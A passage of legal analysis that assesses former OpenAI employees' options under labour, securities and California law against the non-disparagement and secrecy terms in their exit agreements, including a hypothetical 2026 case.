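OpenAI's letters of 23 May 2024 came well before that deadline. They covered both non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). In *Passavant Memorial Area Hospital* (1978), the Board held that to cure a violation, a company must withdraw it promptly and clearly and assure employees that it will respect their Section 7 rights in future. The press accounts of OpenAI's letters mention no such assurance, so a charge filed that summer might still have succeeded.

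The letters give the engineer most of what a successful charge would have won on non-disparagement. If OpenAI now sued over criticism, the engineer could argue that they had relied on the company's written promise. OpenAI might respond that paragraph 19 allows changes to the contract only in a document that both sides sign. A court is unlikely to accept that argument, because a company can normally waive its own rights and paragraph 19 itself refers to waivers.

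Under paragraph 19, waiving one term does not waive any other unless the waiver expressly provides for it. The engineer is therefore presumably still bound by the other promises to keep the agreement's terms confidential, even though Vox has published them, and to keep proprietary information secret. It is unclear whether the release covers the promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships. Paragraph 11 refers to "non-competition, and non-solicitation obligations", but the contract has no paragraph with either name. The non-interference term is the closest to a non-solicitation term, so the engineer would have a good argument that the letter covers it.

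The engineer could argue that OpenAI is still breaking the law by keeping in force the terms it did not release. In *Prime Communications*, the NLRB ordered the employer to post a notice that included a promise not to "issue and/or maintain" broad non-disparagement terms. A late charge about OpenAI's secrecy terms is arguable while *McLaren Macomb* stands, but it would be unlikely to succeed under either of the other tests. A regional office might also decline to pursue the charge because those terms now seem to do little harm.

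The head of the team had the power to hire, which is enough to make someone a supervisor, and supervisors have no Section 7 rights. A charge filed by the team head could have helped the engineers who received the same contract, but probably not the team head.

The May 2024 letter therefore matters more to the team head than to the engineer, because it applied to everyone with the standard terms, whatever their rank, and the NLRB could not have ordered OpenAI to send one for a supervisor's benefit. The SEC and California rules apply to both equally. Neither lost any equity, so either would now sue mainly to have the remaining secrecy terms declared unenforceable, and a judge or arbitrator might ask whether there is still a real dispute.

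### Anyone with a mutual term

OpenAI did not release people whose non-disparagement terms were mutual. They remain bound unless their term is unlawful or the company has agreed to release them.

A signer who is an employee under the Act can make the same argument about terms that remain in force. The argument is stronger for them in one way, because OpenAI announced that it was keeping these terms. A promise from OpenAI not to criticise the signer also does not narrow the signer's own promise. The claim is arguable under *McLaren Macomb* but unlikely to succeed under *Baylor*, because a negotiated deal looks voluntary and the parties negotiated it long before the six-month filing period. Many of these signers were probably too senior for the Act to protect.

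These signers keep some rights whatever they signed. It is settled law that they can report a securities violation to the SEC and disclose unlawful acts in a California workplace, although the California rule has an exception for certain settlements of harassment or discrimination claims that the person had already filed. Contract law offers them less than it offers other signers, because OpenAI's return promise, and any extra money, gave them something new in exchange for silence.

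They could also ask to be released. Anthropic released Neel Nanda from both of his promises when he asked, and OpenAI might find it awkward to refuse a former employee who is willing to release the company from its own promise in return.

### An engineer offered the same text in December 2026

OpenAI says it has removed non-disparagement terms from its standard departure papers. But suppose another AI company in San Francisco copies OpenAI's 2024 text, including the threat to employees' equity, and emails it to a departing research engineer on 7 December 2026.

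The NLRA also covers this engineer, and a charge about the offer would have to reach the NLRB and the company by 7 June 2027. The engineer doesn't need to sign the agreement before filing, as Thompson Coburn (2026) confirms in a summary of *McLaren Macomb*. Under Carey's August memo, regional offices should still take such cases.

The engineer would probably win before a judge, but *McLaren Macomb* may well no longer be good law by the time the case reaches the Board. It would therefore help if the charge described both the broad wording and the equity threat from the beginning, with the letter included as evidence. The wording is the engineer's best argument today, but the threat would matter most if the Board returned to *Baylor*. The waiver of money in paragraph 20 is also worth including, since it might fail even the General Counsel's test.

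The engineer also has some room because the contract expires after seven days but the letter allows sixty days to sign a release. The engineer could offer to sign only a plain release of claims and argue that the equity documents require nothing more. If the company refused and cancelled the units, the cancellation would be a new event with its own six-month filing period. The engineer would then be seeking the return of valuable units as well as a change of wording.

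| Route | Main argument | What it could achieve | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLRB charge | The silence terms are too broad, and the company threatened earned pay | A new offer without the unlawful terms, notice to other signers, perhaps restored units | Arguable; strong until the Board changes the test |
| Report to the SEC | The contract waives recoveries and requires consent to disclose | A fine for the company and letters to signers | Arguable; a personal award is unlikely |
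| California Government Code 12964.5 | The required notice is missing | Freedom to disclose unlawful acts, perhaps to criticise generally | Settled for unlawful acts; arguable for the rest |
| California Labor Code 232 and 232.5 | The company required silence about pay and working conditions | Freedom to discuss both, perhaps civil penalties | Arguable |
| California contract law | The company gave nothing new, or the terms are unconscionable | Keeping the units without the silence terms | Arguable |
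| SB 53 | The contract blocks reports of catastrophic risk | A court order and legal fees | Unlikely, unless the engineer's job includes managing those risks |

If the engineer worked on catastrophic risk, paragraph 5 would allow a report to the Attorney General. Paragraph 12 is more likely to breach SB 53, because it would stop the engineer from taking a dangerous result to a former colleague whose job is to investigate it. Whether this is a breach is open to dispute, because the law does not mention former employees.

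Paragraph 20 would make the private claims more expensive to bring, because it sends them to an arbitrator in San Francisco, splits the fees equally and makes the loser pay the winner's lawyers. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), California's Supreme Court held that a company that imposes arbitration as a condition of employment cannot make employees pay costs they would not face in court, at least for claims based on rights they cannot waive. Whether this protects someone who is leaving is open to argument, because an exit agreement is not a condition of employment. Paragraph 18 is more helpful, because if a judge or arbitrator strikes out an unlawful term, the rest of the contract survives, including the company's promise that the engineer keeps the units.
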